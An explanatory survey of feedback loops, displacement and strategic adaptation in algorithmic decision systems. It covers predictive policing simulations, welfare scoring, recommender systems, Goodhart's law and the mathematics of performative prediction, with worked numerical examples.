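# Side effects and feedback loops of algorithmic interventions in social systems

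## Three kinds of side effect, and the settings where they are studied

Police departments in the United States and Britain have used software to forecast where crime will occur so that they can send patrols there. The software bases its forecasts on records of past crime, often arrests. Officers then make new arrests where they patrol, those arrests enter the records, and the software forecasts crime in the same places again. Recorded crime there can rise even if the number of offences has not changed.

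This kind of cycle is called a feedback loop. Researchers also study two other side effects that can follow when governments and online platforms act on computed scores. One is displacement, in which a problem moves to another place or other people. The other is strategic adaptation, in which people change what they do or report to get a better decision. All three can appear even if the score is accurate when it is first used, so a test against past data may well miss them.

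### Basic terms

An algorithmic intervention is a decision or action that is triggered or guided by a computed score or rule and meant to change something in the world. The computation can be as simple as a weighted sum of five facts about a household. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that putting a prediction into use amounts to a change of policy, because it changes how officials make decisions. Good predictions therefore do not guarantee good results. One of their examples is Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropout, which an observational study suggested had little or no effect on students' success.

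A side effect is a consequence, good or bad, that the designers of an intervention did not aim for. In *Rethinking Optimization*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025) compare such consequences to what economists call externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on third parties and are left out of the quantity someone is trying to optimise. Their example is a company that assigns time slots at the water cooler, which shortens the queue but also stops the staff from talking to each other. "Side effect" is the wider term because it also covers effects on the people an intervention treats.

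A feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's decisions alter the data or behaviour on which its later decisions depend. It can amplify a disturbance or damp it. Suppose a district's record overstates crime by 10 incidents. If each round of patrolling and recording multiplies the overstatement by 1.2, it grows to about 62 after ten rounds, and if the multiplier is 0.8, it shrinks to about 1. Real loops rarely have a constant multiplier, and a city has a limited number of officers, so growth must eventually flatten. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, point out that an amplifying loop is certain to be unstable only in a linear system, and that a ceiling can stabilise it. The loop may still settle at a badly wrong value. In runaway feedback, a loop amplifies small initial differences until the system's estimate no longer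 tracks the true value.

Engineers call amplifying loops "positive" and damping loops "negative". Other writers use these words to mean good and bad. Nokhiz and colleagues, for example, call a downward spiral of morale a negative loop, although it amplifies. The terms "amplifying" and "damping" avoid this ambiguity.

A feedback loop can reduce a bias or make it worse. In one simulation by Pagan and colleagues, a platform initially underestimated one group's interest in an item by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and users' later clicks corrected the error almost completely. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which used crime data from Baltimore, found that bias grew in most scenarios. When the pattern of crime shifted during the simulation, however, police attention moved to other neighbourhoods and the trend could reverse.

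Displacement is the movement of a harm, cost or demand from the people or places treated to others. It is the harmful kind of spillover, which is any effect of an intervention on those it does not treat. Spillovers can also be beneficial, as when burglars avoid both a patrolled street and the streets next to it. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt's argument that predictive policing can suppress crime where police concentrate their resources and increase it where they watch less. This argument is about how offenders respond to policing, and measuring how much crime moves requires field studies.

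Strategic adaptation occurs when people change their behaviour or what they report to get a better decision from a rule they know or guess. It need not be dishonest. A student who learns that a college weighs test scores heavily may study the subject harder, or may pay for coaching that raises the score but teaches little else. The college cannot tell from the score alone which the student did.

### Error and inherited bias

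Systems also do harm without any of these mechanisms. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme miscalculated social security overpayments and pursued vulnerable people for the money, as Baumann recounts in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025). A Royal Commission called it a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a verdict that *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) quotes. Nobody had to change their behaviour for those debts to be wrong; the calculation was wrong from the start. (The scheme also caused a sharp fall in public trust in the agencies that ran it, which was a consequence of a different sort.)

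Bias already in the data is a separate fault. Baumann describes a widely used American health-care algorithm that favoured white patients over Black patients because its designers used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for how much care the patient needed. The calculations were correct, but the spending records were distorted before the algorithm used them.

A rough way to tell the causes apart is to imagine running the system for a single day and then switching it off. A faulty formula or a biased record does its damage within that day. A feedback loop needs at least a second round, while displacement and adaptation need time for people to react. In practice the causes mix, because a feedback loop often starts from a bias already in the data, as when arrest records reflect where officers chose to look.

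### The cycle, stage by stage

Most of these systems follow the same circuit:

data → model → decision → human response → new data → model again

A bank considering a loan, for example, wants to know the applicant's real ability to repay, θ, which it cannot observe. It can observe features x, such as a credit score, and later an outcome y, which is repayment or default. An analyst uses past pairs of x and y to fit a function f that predicts a new applicant's chance of repayment, ŷ = f(x). The bank usually lends if ŷ reaches some cut-off. The applicant then reacts, and a new pair of x and y may later join the data used to fit the next version of f.

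Pagan and colleagues distinguish five routes by which the decision can act back on this circuit.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes before the system at all | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them, so its makers collect even less of their speech |
| Individual | People's real characteristics (θ) | News recommendations shift a reader's opinions |
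| Feature | The characteristics on record (x) | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score |
| Outcome | The result itself (y) | A high interest rate, set because of a predicted default, makes default likelier |
| Model | Which results enter the data | A lender learns about repayment only from people who received a loan |

The model loop depends on selective observation, the recording of outcomes only for the places or people a system selects. This happens in the patrol example. The model loop requires less than the others, since the data become skewed even if nobody outside the police changes their behaviour. Refitting a model on new data is not enough to create this loop. If the lender could learn how every applicant would have fared, including those it refused, the new data would not depend on its decisions and this loop would not form.

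Strategic adaptation occurs at the human response and can change either θ or x. A student who studies harder changes θ, while one who buys coaching mainly changes x. Pagan and colleagues call both cases "adversarial" loops and acknowledge that the two are sometimes hard to tell apart.

Displacement enters at the same stage but often does not feed back into the system, because it harms people or places about which the system has little data. If burglars move to a district where few residents report crime, the next crime figures look like a success. The categories can also overlap. In a model that Pagan and colleagues discuss, an inspector cannot visit every site, and incidents fall at inspected sites and rise at uninspected ones. They class this as an adversarial loop, but it could also reasonably be called displacement.

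A feedback loop can also break at the decision, if people don't act on the algorithm's output. Liu and colleagues cite a large pilot study in which researchers gave some caseworkers a tool that suggested the best employment programme for each job seeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it.

Drawing the circuit for a particular institution can reveal feedback loops that its designers missed. *Visibility Allocation Systems* (2025) applies this method to school choice. The resulting circuit contains a loop that can reward schools for acting strategically and widen inequalities among students.

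### Policing, welfare and recommendation

Place-based predictive policing forecasts crime for small areas, not for named individuals. The best-known product is PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, from an American company. It takes in historical and current crime data and, according to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), advises a police department where to send resources and where to withdraw them. The advice on withdrawal matters a good deal for displacement. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists the declared advantages as a police presence that prevents crime and more efficient use of officers through a focus on hot spots, which are small areas with much recorded crime. West Midlands Police in England has used a narrower model for knife crime.

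The kind of mathematics behind PredPol works well for earthquakes, but the *Primer* relays a simple explanation of why crime is harder to predict. Seismographs are everywhere, so they record earthquakes wherever they happen. Police records combine reported incidents, which come from residents, with discovered incidents, which officers find on patrol. Residents of some areas report less than others, and officers discover crime only where they are.

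Welfare agencies use scores for two different purposes, one of which is to choose who receives help. In countries where many people work informally and have no payslips, governments often rely on a proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's poverty from traits an interviewer can see or ask about, such as housing and assets. Statisticians usually derive the formula's weights from a survey that measured the full consumption of a sample of households. The test is meant to direct a limited budget to the poorest without an income check, which the state could not carry out.

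An invented formula shows how it works. Every household starts at 100 points, gains 15 for a metal roof and 20 for a motorbike, and loses 5 for each child. Households below 110 receive cash. A family with three children, a metal roof and a motorbike scores 120 and gets nothing. If the interviewer never sees the motorbike, the same family scores 100 and qualifies. The formula can therefore mistakenly exclude a family that is desperately poor, and families can adapt strategically by hiding what they own.

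The other job is scoring people who already claim a benefit for possible fraud. Agencies compute the scores from records they hold and use them to help decide whom to investigate. The public justification is that this protects public money and keeps benefits for those entitled to them. Baumann reports that a Dutch system for detecting childcare benefit fraud disproportionately targeted low-income families and minorities, and led to wrongful accusations with devastating financial consequences. Fraud scores share a weakness with patrol forecasts, because investigators can find fraud only among the claimants they investigate.

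Agencies also score people to ration services. Austria's public employment service rated job seekers on their prospects, and Baumann notes that women, older people and disabled people systematically received lower scores, which reduced their access to support. If less support keeps them out of work longer, later data will seem to confirm the low scores. Agencies can also use this kind of tool for outreach. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, Baumann and colleagues built a system to help officials offer rental assistance to tenants before they ask for it.

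A recommender system chooses which items to show each user and in what order, usually by predicting the user's response from clicks, viewing time and other past behaviour. The claimed benefit is that people find songs, news or job advertisements that interest them among far more material than they could search. The people who receive the recommendations also supply the next round of data, often within seconds. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform of 1,000 users on which people left if it did not recommend a certain item to them, and newcomers tended to resemble those who had stayed. The group with less interest in the item shrank from 504 users to 89. The simulation's rules are severe, since real users do not quit over one missing recommendation, but it shows how a platform's audience can come to fit its recommendations.

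### Older statements of the problem

The American sociologist Robert Merton described the general problem in a 1936 essay on "the unanticipated consequences of purposive social action". He traced such consequences to ignorance, error, an interest in the immediate result so strong that people disregard everything else, and values that forbid them to consider the outcome. He did not assume that the consequences must be bad. He also observed that a public prediction can change the situation it describes and so fail to come true, which anticipates the idea of a feedback loop.

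In the 1970s, the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed what is now called Campbell's law, an early account of strategic adaptation, particularly by the officials who produce the data. He argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the social process it was supposed to monitor. In one of his examples, superiors judged police departments by the share of crimes they solved, so officers could leave complaints unrecorded until they had solved them. He added that for many crimes, a change in the rate reflects what the police are doing more than what offenders are doing. The patrol loop depends on this effect of police activity on crime rates.

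Goodhart's law came out of British monetary policy. In his memoir *Whither Now?*, the economist Charles Goodhart recalls finding, at the Bank of England around 1970, that the demand for money had a fairly stable relation to incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this as one argument for dropping direct controls on credit, which ended in 1971. Banks then began to compete for deposits by offering much better interest rates, and within a couple of years the relation broke down for the broad measure of money. Goodhart noticed that in most developed countries the relation almost always failed worst for the measure the central bank preferred. This led him to write a joking footnote for a conference in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original wording, that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed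 upon it for control purposes".

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave a more memorable version: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry on open research, dates her version to 1997. Her wording suits exam results and other cases of strategic adaptation. Goodhart's own version is broader because it also covers cases without gaming. The banks did not need to game the Bank of England's statistics; they were competing for customers under new rules, and the old pattern stopped holding.

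The Lucas critique, which the American economist Robert Lucas published in 1976, explains why this should be expected. Economists of the time judged a proposed policy by putting it into equations they had fitted to past data. In simplified form, next year's economy was F(y, x, b), where y is this year's economy, x is policy and b is the habits of households and firms. Economists usually changed x and held b fixed. But people choose their habits based on the policy they expect, so a new policy rule changes b. For instance, if a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, people will spend a larger share of their after-tax income, and a forecast based on their old habits will immediately be wrong.

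Lucas anticipated strategic adaptation in its most general form, as well as what machine-learning researchers now call performative prediction, in which using a model changes the distribution of the data it predicts. He advised making rules public, contrary to the common instinct to keep scoring rules secret. Outsiders have some hope of forecasting how people will respond to a rule that everyone knows and understands, but very little if the authorities change course without saying so.

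## Predictions that change what they predict

Almost fifty years before Lucas published his critique, the economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, doubted that anyone could forecast an economy accurately. In his 1928 thesis he argued that an authoritative, widely published forecast changes what people do, and so changes the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts that he thought the tools of economic theory and statistics could not solve this problem, and that it separated social events from natural ones, which do not change when someone publishes a forecast.

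### The fixed-point reply

Twenty-six years later, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) replied in *The Predictability of Social Events*, using prices as their case, and Herbert Simon replied with a study of election forecasts. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which cannot influence events, from public ones, which can. Let ŷ be a public prediction and R(ŷ) the outcome that follows its publication. The prediction comes true if ŷ = R(ŷ), which makes ŷ a fixed point of R.

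Suppose a candidate would win 54% of the vote if the published forecast showed a tie, and each point the forecast gives the candidate above 50% attracts another 0.2 points from voters who like to back a winner. A forecast of 54% would be wrong, because publishing it would raise the candidate's share to 54.8%, but a forecast of 55% would be correct, because publishing it would raise the share to 55%.

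Simon showed that such a number exists whenever R has no jumps. On a graph with the prediction on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1, the two are equal along the diagonal. The curve of R starts on or above the diagonal at a prediction of 0 and ends on or below it at a prediction of 1. Because the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

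This proves that a correct forecast exists, but a forecaster still has to know R to find it. Evidence about R is often poor, even for elections. According to *Are Polls and Probabilities Self-Fulfilling Prophecies?*, research on whether polls draw voters towards the majority is surprisingly limited.

Institutions also often create jumps because they act on cut-offs. Suppose a school helps every student whose predicted risk of dropping out is at least 50%, and help cuts a student's true risk from 60% to 30%. No prediction for that student can be correct, because any prediction of 50% or more leads to a risk of 30%, and any lower prediction leaves the risk at 60%. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) shows that, in a model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data, even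 if the economy is otherwise well-behaved.

### Self-fulfilling and self-negating predictions

A self-fulfilling prediction makes the predicted outcome more likely. If a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it. A self-negating prediction makes the predicted outcome less likely, as when a navigation service reports that a road is clear and so many drivers take it that it becomes congested.

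*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, compares two kinds of hospital model. One estimates a patient's chance of dying. If doctors respond to a high score by withdrawing life-saving treatment, the patient may die because of the score. The other estimates the chance that a patient will be readmitted soon after discharge, and staff respond to a high score by arranging follow-up care that prevents the readmission.

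Retraining on the new records biases the two models in opposite directions. The mortality model overestimates risk because the deaths it helped to cause appear to confirm its predictions. The readmission model underestimates risk because patients who would have returned without follow-up are recorded as having stayed well. The hospital may then stop offering follow-up to the patients it was protecting.

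Measured accuracy makes the mortality model look better than it is and the readmission model look worse. Fybish and Susnjak note that self-negation can also reduce public trust in forecasters, because if a warning about an epidemic leads people to take precautions and the epidemic stays small, many will conclude that the warning was wrong.

Whether a score is self-fulfilling or self-defeating depends on how the institution uses it. A lender whose high interest rates cause the defaults it predicted could instead use the same scores to offer easier repayment terms, which would make default less likely.

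### Performative prediction

In 2020 Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt gave this problem a general form for machine learning. Ordinary training assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and his colleagues let the distribution depend on the model. They wrote it D(θ), the distribution of people's features and outcomes after an institution starts using the model with parameters θ. Here θ stands for the numbers that training adjusts, and no longer for a loan applicant's ability to repay.

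A loss measures how bad one prediction is, for instance by the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Risk(θ, D) is the average loss of model θ on distribution D. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

Because θ appears twice, there are two possible goals. A performatively stable model, θ_S, has the lowest loss of any model on D(θ_S), the data that result from deploying it. A performatively optimal model has the lowest PR(θ), where each candidate is evaluated on the data that its own deployment would produce.

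An analyst can check stability by fitting a new model to the existing data and seeing whether it beats the current one. Optimality is much harder to check, since existing data generally do not show what would happen under a model that nobody has deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

The usual response to changing data is to retrain repeatedly, fitting each new model to the data collected after the previous one was deployed. A model is stable if retraining on the data collected after its deployment yields the same model.

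### A worked example

In a simple example, a group of borrowers look identical to a lender, so the model is a single number θ, their predicted risk of default. The lender charges more interest when θ is higher, and the true probability of default is 0.1 + 0.5θ.

Suppose the lender starts with θ = 0.6. Then 40% of borrowers default, so the best fit to the new data is 0.4. With θ = 0.4 the default rate falls to 30%, and the next two rounds of retraining give 0.3 and 0.25. The sequence approaches 0.2, where the lender predicts that 20% of borrowers will default and 20% do. The average squared loss there is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

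Now suppose the lender predicts 0 for everybody and charges the lowest rate. Ten per cent default, so the prediction is too low on average, but the squared loss is only 0.10 and half as many people default. For this group PR(θ) is 0.1 + 0.3θ, so zero is the optimal prediction. Retraining will never settle there, because at θ = 0, 10% of borrowers default and the next model will predict 0.1.

In other cases a high score θ brings help, so that the probability of a bad outcome is 0.6 − 0.5θ. Starting from 0.6, repeated retraining gives 0.3, 0.45 and 0.375, and converges on 0.4, alternating below and above it. This loop reduces the rate of bad outcomes from 60% without help to 40% at the stable point, whereas the loop in the lending case doubled the rate that borrowers would have had at the lowest interest.

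| Risk predicted for everyone | Lending: share who default | Lending: squared loss | Help: share with a bad outcome | Help: squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.10 | 60% | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 20% (stable) | 0.16 | 50% | 0.34 |
| 0.4 | 30% | 0.22 | 40% (stable) | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0.28 | 30% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.40 | 10% | 0.90 |

In the lending case, the prediction with the lowest loss also happens to be the best for borrowers. In the help case, the fewest people suffer when the institution predicts a bad outcome for everyone and helps them all, but this is also the least accurate prediction it could make. An analyst who minimised performative risk would predict about 0.43 and leave nearly 39% of people with a bad outcome.

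### When retraining converges

Perdomo, Zrnic and their co-authors proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε is the most that the distribution of the data can change when θ changes by one unit. This change is measured by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. The number γ is the minimum curvature of the loss around its lowest point. When γ is large, the data determine the best model precisely. The number β is the most that the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit.

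The proof traces how a change in the deployed model carries through one round. If the model moves by one unit, the data move by at most ε, so the slope of the average loss changes by at most βε. Since the loss curves by at least γ, its minimum moves by at most βε/γ. If βε/γ is below 1, the model gets closer to the stable model each round, with the distance multiplied by at most βε/γ.

In the lending example, ε is 0.5, and γ and β are both 2, as they always are for a single number under squared loss. The factor is therefore 0.5, which is why the distance from 0.2 halved in every round (0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05).

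If the condition fails, retraining may still converge, but it is not guaranteed to. Suppose that when a lender predicts a bad outcome with probability θ, the actual probability becomes 1 − θ. A prediction of 0.5 would be correct, but a lender who starts at 0.6 will retrain to 0.4, then back to 0.6, and so on forever. Fybish and Susnjak list this kind of oscillation among the known risks of retraining.

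A strong self-fulfilling effect is worse. Suppose a predicted default probability of θ makes the actual probability 1.5θ − 0.25, limited to between 0 and 1. Starting from a prediction of 0.52, repeated retraining gives 0.53, 0.545, 0.5675 and eventually 1. Starting from 0.48, it falls to 0. Both endpoints are stable and have a squared loss of zero, so no measure of accuracy can distinguish the outcome where everybody defaults from the one where nobody does.

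*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, restates a bound from the 2020 work on the distance between a stable model and an optimal one. The distance is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. The two models are therefore close together when the effect on the data is weak. In the lending example, the bound is 0.5 and the actual distance is 0.2. The bound limits the difference in parameters but not the effect on people, and in this example a gap of 0.2 was enough to double the number of defaults.

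### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk of a new model θ, as seen from a world in which model φ is in use, into two parts:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first part is the new model's loss on present data, and reducing it is ordinary learning. The second part, called steering, is the change in loss that comes from moving the data.

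In the lending example, the two parts have opposite signs. On the data that exist at the stable point, switching from 0.2 to 0 raises the loss from 0.16 to 0.20, so an institution that judges candidate models only on past records would reject the change. Once the lower interest rate has taken effect, however, the loss falls from 0.20 to 0.10.

Steering may benefit only the institution. A platform may find it easier to make its users more predictable than to predict them better, and no one could tell from a low loss which it had done. How much it can steer depends on its reach, as Morgenstern already recognised when he contrasted a monopoly forecast with competing ones. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define "performative power" as the most that a firm can change its users' data, on average, by changing its algorithm. In one of their simple economic models, having just two firms with perfectly interchangeable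 services reduces this power to zero, but real platforms are rarely so easy to swap.

### Accurate forecasts that nobody should want

The 2020 theorem applies only when the data change smoothly with the model, so it does not cover the school with its 50% cut-off. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) removed this requirement for cases where a prediction affects a person's outcome but not the features used to predict it. He proved that accurate predictions then always exist and that an algorithm can find them efficiently, however abruptly people or institutions react.

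"Accurate" here means calibrated, so that among people given a 30% prediction, about 30% have the outcome. Perdomo's result also covers a stronger form of calibration, which requires predictions to match outcomes within many groups at once.

His method borrows algorithms that make one prediction at a time and use each outcome to adjust the next prediction so that past errors cancel out. These algorithms work even against an opponent who picks each outcome after seeing the prediction, so they also work when the prediction itself influences the outcome. After n rounds, the analyst keeps all n prediction rules and picks one at random for each new person. The remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as much data roughly halves it.

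Choosing predictions at random gets around the missing fixed point. In the school example, suppose the forecaster predicts 50% for a randomly chosen third of the students and 49.9% for the rest. The first group gets help and 30% of them drop out, while the second gets none and 60% drop out. Overall, half the students drop out, almost exactly as predicted, so the forecast passes any test that treats 49.9% and 50% as practically the same number. It would fail badly on a test that separated the two groups. If the school had helped everyone, the dropout rate would have been 30%.

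Perdomo proved that for yes-or-no outcomes and squared loss, a calibrated forecast of this kind is stable, but it can be far from optimal. In his example, the outcome's probability is one percentage point above the prediction when the prediction is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. The calibrated forecast stays around 50% and has a squared loss of about 0.25, the worst possible in that setting. Predicting 0% or 100% would give a loss of 0.01.

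This answers Morgenstern, but it should not reassure anyone who runs a scoring system. Accurate social prediction is possible in principle, but accuracy is a poor goal when the forecast affects the outcome. In *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022), Michael Kim and Perdomo had already called accuracy a "paradoxical notion" in such cases. They pointed out that the loss function can reward good outcomes instead of correct predictions.

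If the loss is the number of bad outcomes, the institution in the help case would predict 1 for everyone. The prediction would then function as a decision to provide help rather than a forecast. It would be clearer to estimate each person's outcome with and without help, and then decide who gets help. This matters more when places are limited, because the people at highest risk are not always those who would benefit most.

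Kehrenberg and colleagues advise against adjusting election forecasts for how voters will react to them, even if this would make the forecasts more accurate. They think election forecasts should stay simple enough to audit and free of any attempt to manipulate voters.

### How little anyone has measured

All of this depends on the distribution map D(θ), which researchers have hardly ever observed. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has recorded a real one by deploying a series of models and collecting the data that followed each. Such a record is impractical because it covers only the models somebody tried, becomes useless if the institution changes the type of model, and may be expensive or unethical to collect. A bank might have to wait years for its customers to adjust to each version.

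Most experiments therefore start from a real but static dataset, such as a set of credit records, and add an invented rule for how people respond. The most common rule comes from strategic classification, the special case in which people spend effort or money to change their features and get a better decision. These experiments can test whether an algorithm copes with the assumed response, but not whether real borrowers respond that way or whether ε is above or below γ/β for any lender.

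*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) explains why even part of D(θ) is difficult to estimate from ordinary records. A deployed model usually gives the same prediction to everyone with the same features. If borrowers with a certain history are all charged a high interest rate and often default, one cannot tell from the records whether the history or the rate was responsible.

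Researchers can identify the effect of a prediction if the model includes some randomness, or if it issues only a few distinct scores, so that very similar people receive different ones. They may also be able to identify it if the model is much more complex than the true relationship between features and outcomes. In every case, the institution must have stored the predictions along with the outcomes.

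An institution that ignores how its predictions affect outcomes will misjudge its next model. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that when outcomes shift in proportion to the prediction, the extra error grows with the square of the effect's strength and with the average squared difference between the old and new predictions. It is therefore fairly safe to test small updates on old records, but not radical redesigns.

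Assuming a form for D(θ) reduces the amount of data needed but introduces its own errors. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) considers an analyst who knows the response only to within a certain range. Part of the error grows in proportion to the width of that range, and no amount of pre-deployment data can remove that part.

Theorists have also relaxed the basic framework's assumptions that there is only one institution and that the population finishes adjusting before the next model is deployed. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe versions in which only some people react in each round. If half of the borrowers in the lending example react each time, retraining from 0.6 gives 0.5 and 0.425 instead of 0.4 and 0.3. Retraining still converges to the same value, but a lender who measured the model's effect on defaults early would underestimate it. In other versions, several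 institutions score the same people. Retraining can still converge under suitable conditions, but competition can also produce chaotic swings.

Two field studies come closer to real measurement. In one, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, researchers used a browser extension to rearrange search results at random. Consistently moving the top result down cut its traffic by as much as 66%. This is a large effect of ranking on behaviour, but it concerns short-term clicks, not lasting changes in what people want.

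The other is the study that found little or no benefit from Wisconsin's dropout warnings. It in effect tested for self-negation, because if the warnings had worked, students flagged as high-risk should have graduated more often than similar students who were not flagged. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner conjecture that every significant social prediction problem is performative to some degree. The Wisconsin result suggests that the degree can be very small, even when the purpose of the prediction is to change the outcome.

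## How a patrol algorithm learns from its own patrols

A patrol forecast can change later crime data just by changing where officers look, because officers write many of the records themselves. A dropout warning can change later data only if teachers or students act on it. Most of the research on this feedback loop in policing concerns PredPol.

### The aftershock model

PredPol's developers took their model from seismology. An earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks for a while, and a burglary raises the chance of another one nearby, since burglars often return to places where they have succeeded. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, set out the version they tested with police in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. The software divides the map into boxes 150 metres square, about the size of a city block, and calculates the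 expected rate of crime in each box n at time t:

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The sum runs over all earlier crimes in the box, at times tᵢ. The background rate μₙ represents the lasting risk of the place. Here θ has a new meaning, the average number of further crimes that one crime triggers. The number ω sets how quickly the extra risk fades.

Suppose a box has a background rate of 0.02 crimes a day, or about seven a year, with θ = 0.3 and ω = 0.1. A burglary adds 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 to the rate, raising it to 0.05. A week later, the addition has shrunk to about 0.015. Summed over all the days after the burglary, the addition comes to 0.3 crimes, which is θ.

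Nobody can observe which crimes triggered which, so the software has to estimate this as well. It starts with a guess at the parameters and calculates the probability that each crime belongs to the background. If a second burglary happens a week after the first, the background rate is 0.02 and the total rate is about 0.035, so the probability that the second burglary belongs to the background is 57%. The software then recalculates the parameters from these probabilities and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize. In the trials, it did this at 4 a.m. every day, using the previous 365 days of records, and mapped the 20 highest-ranked boxes in each police division.

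Every tᵢ in the formula is the time of a recorded crime. If an officer finds an offence that nobody would have reported, the new record immediately raises the rate in the example by 0.03. It can also raise the background rate by up to 1/365, or about 0.0027, for as long as it stays in the data. Even increases this small can keep a box in the top 20.

### Lum and Isaac's Oakland simulation

Kristian Lum and William Isaac made the feedback argument widely known with *To predict and serve?* (2016), a study of drug crime in Oakland, California. Drug crime suited the study because health surveys measure drug use independently of the police. To estimate how many drug users lived in each part of Oakland, they combined a 2011 national survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents matching the city's demographics.

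Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but two areas, around West Oakland and International Boulevard, had about 200 times as many drug arrests in police records as elsewhere in the city. Both areas have largely non-white and low-income populations.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. Its forecasts would have led police to target Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across racial groups. The forecasts reproduced a skew that was already in the records, so this result doesn't involve a feedback loop.

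They added the loop in a second simulation by assuming that officers would observe 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. These extra incidents went into the data for later forecasts. Compared with a run without them, the predicted crime rate in targeted places rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation gives no estimate of how strong the loop would be in the real Oakland.

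PredPol objected that it used neither drug offences nor arrests to make its predictions (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021, *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*). The developers of HunchLab, a rival product, likewise said that their crime data came from victims. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data included reports that had not led to an arrest, and that residents' willingness to report also varies between neighbourhoods. Other critics had pointed out that the estimates placed drug use at users' homes, although people also take drugs elsewhere. Lum answered that the loop would arise even if those estimates were wrong.

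She was right about that, but the objection about data still matters. A burglary victim may well call the police whether or not a patrol car has just passed, whereas drug possession usually enters the records only because an officer found it. The loop should therefore be much weaker for burglary. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* similarly identifies offences that officers discover through stop and search as especially prone to feedback.

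### An urn with two areas

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the problem to a model simple enough to solve. One officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn contains a red ball for every past record of crime in A and a black ball for every one in B. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the area it represents and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. The aim is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

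Suppose first that crime is equally common in both areas, and that the urn starts with six red balls and four black ones. The next ball to be added is red with probability 0.6, which makes the red share 7/11, and black with probability 0.4, which makes it 6/11. The expected share is therefore

0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6

On average the share does not change, so it has no tendency to move towards the correct value of 50%. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. Each new ball has less influence than the one before, so the share eventually settles. *Variations on Reinforced Random Walks* (2023) gives the standard result that the final share is drawn at random from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting balls.

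With one ball of each colour at the start, every final share is equally likely, so there is a 20% chance that one of two identical areas will end up with more than 90% of the patrols. With six red balls and four black, the final red share averages 60%, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. With 600 and 400, the average is still 60%, but the standard deviation falls to 1.5 points. A longer initial record therefore fixes its bias more firmly, whereas more data would normally improve a forecast. If the officer chose an area by tossing a coin every day, the records would converge on the correct 50%.

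Now suppose the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Area A has 10/21 of the crime, or 47.6%, and should get that share of the patrols. If x is the current share of red balls, the share of newly added balls that are red is

0.10x / (0.10x + 0.11(1 − x))

At x = 50% this fraction is 47.6%, so x starts to fall. When x reaches 47.6%, the correct value, only 45.2% of new balls are red, so x keeps falling. The fraction is smaller than x for every x between 0 and 1, so x tends to 0. Through this runaway feedback, a difference of one percentage point between the areas eventually sends all the patrols to B.

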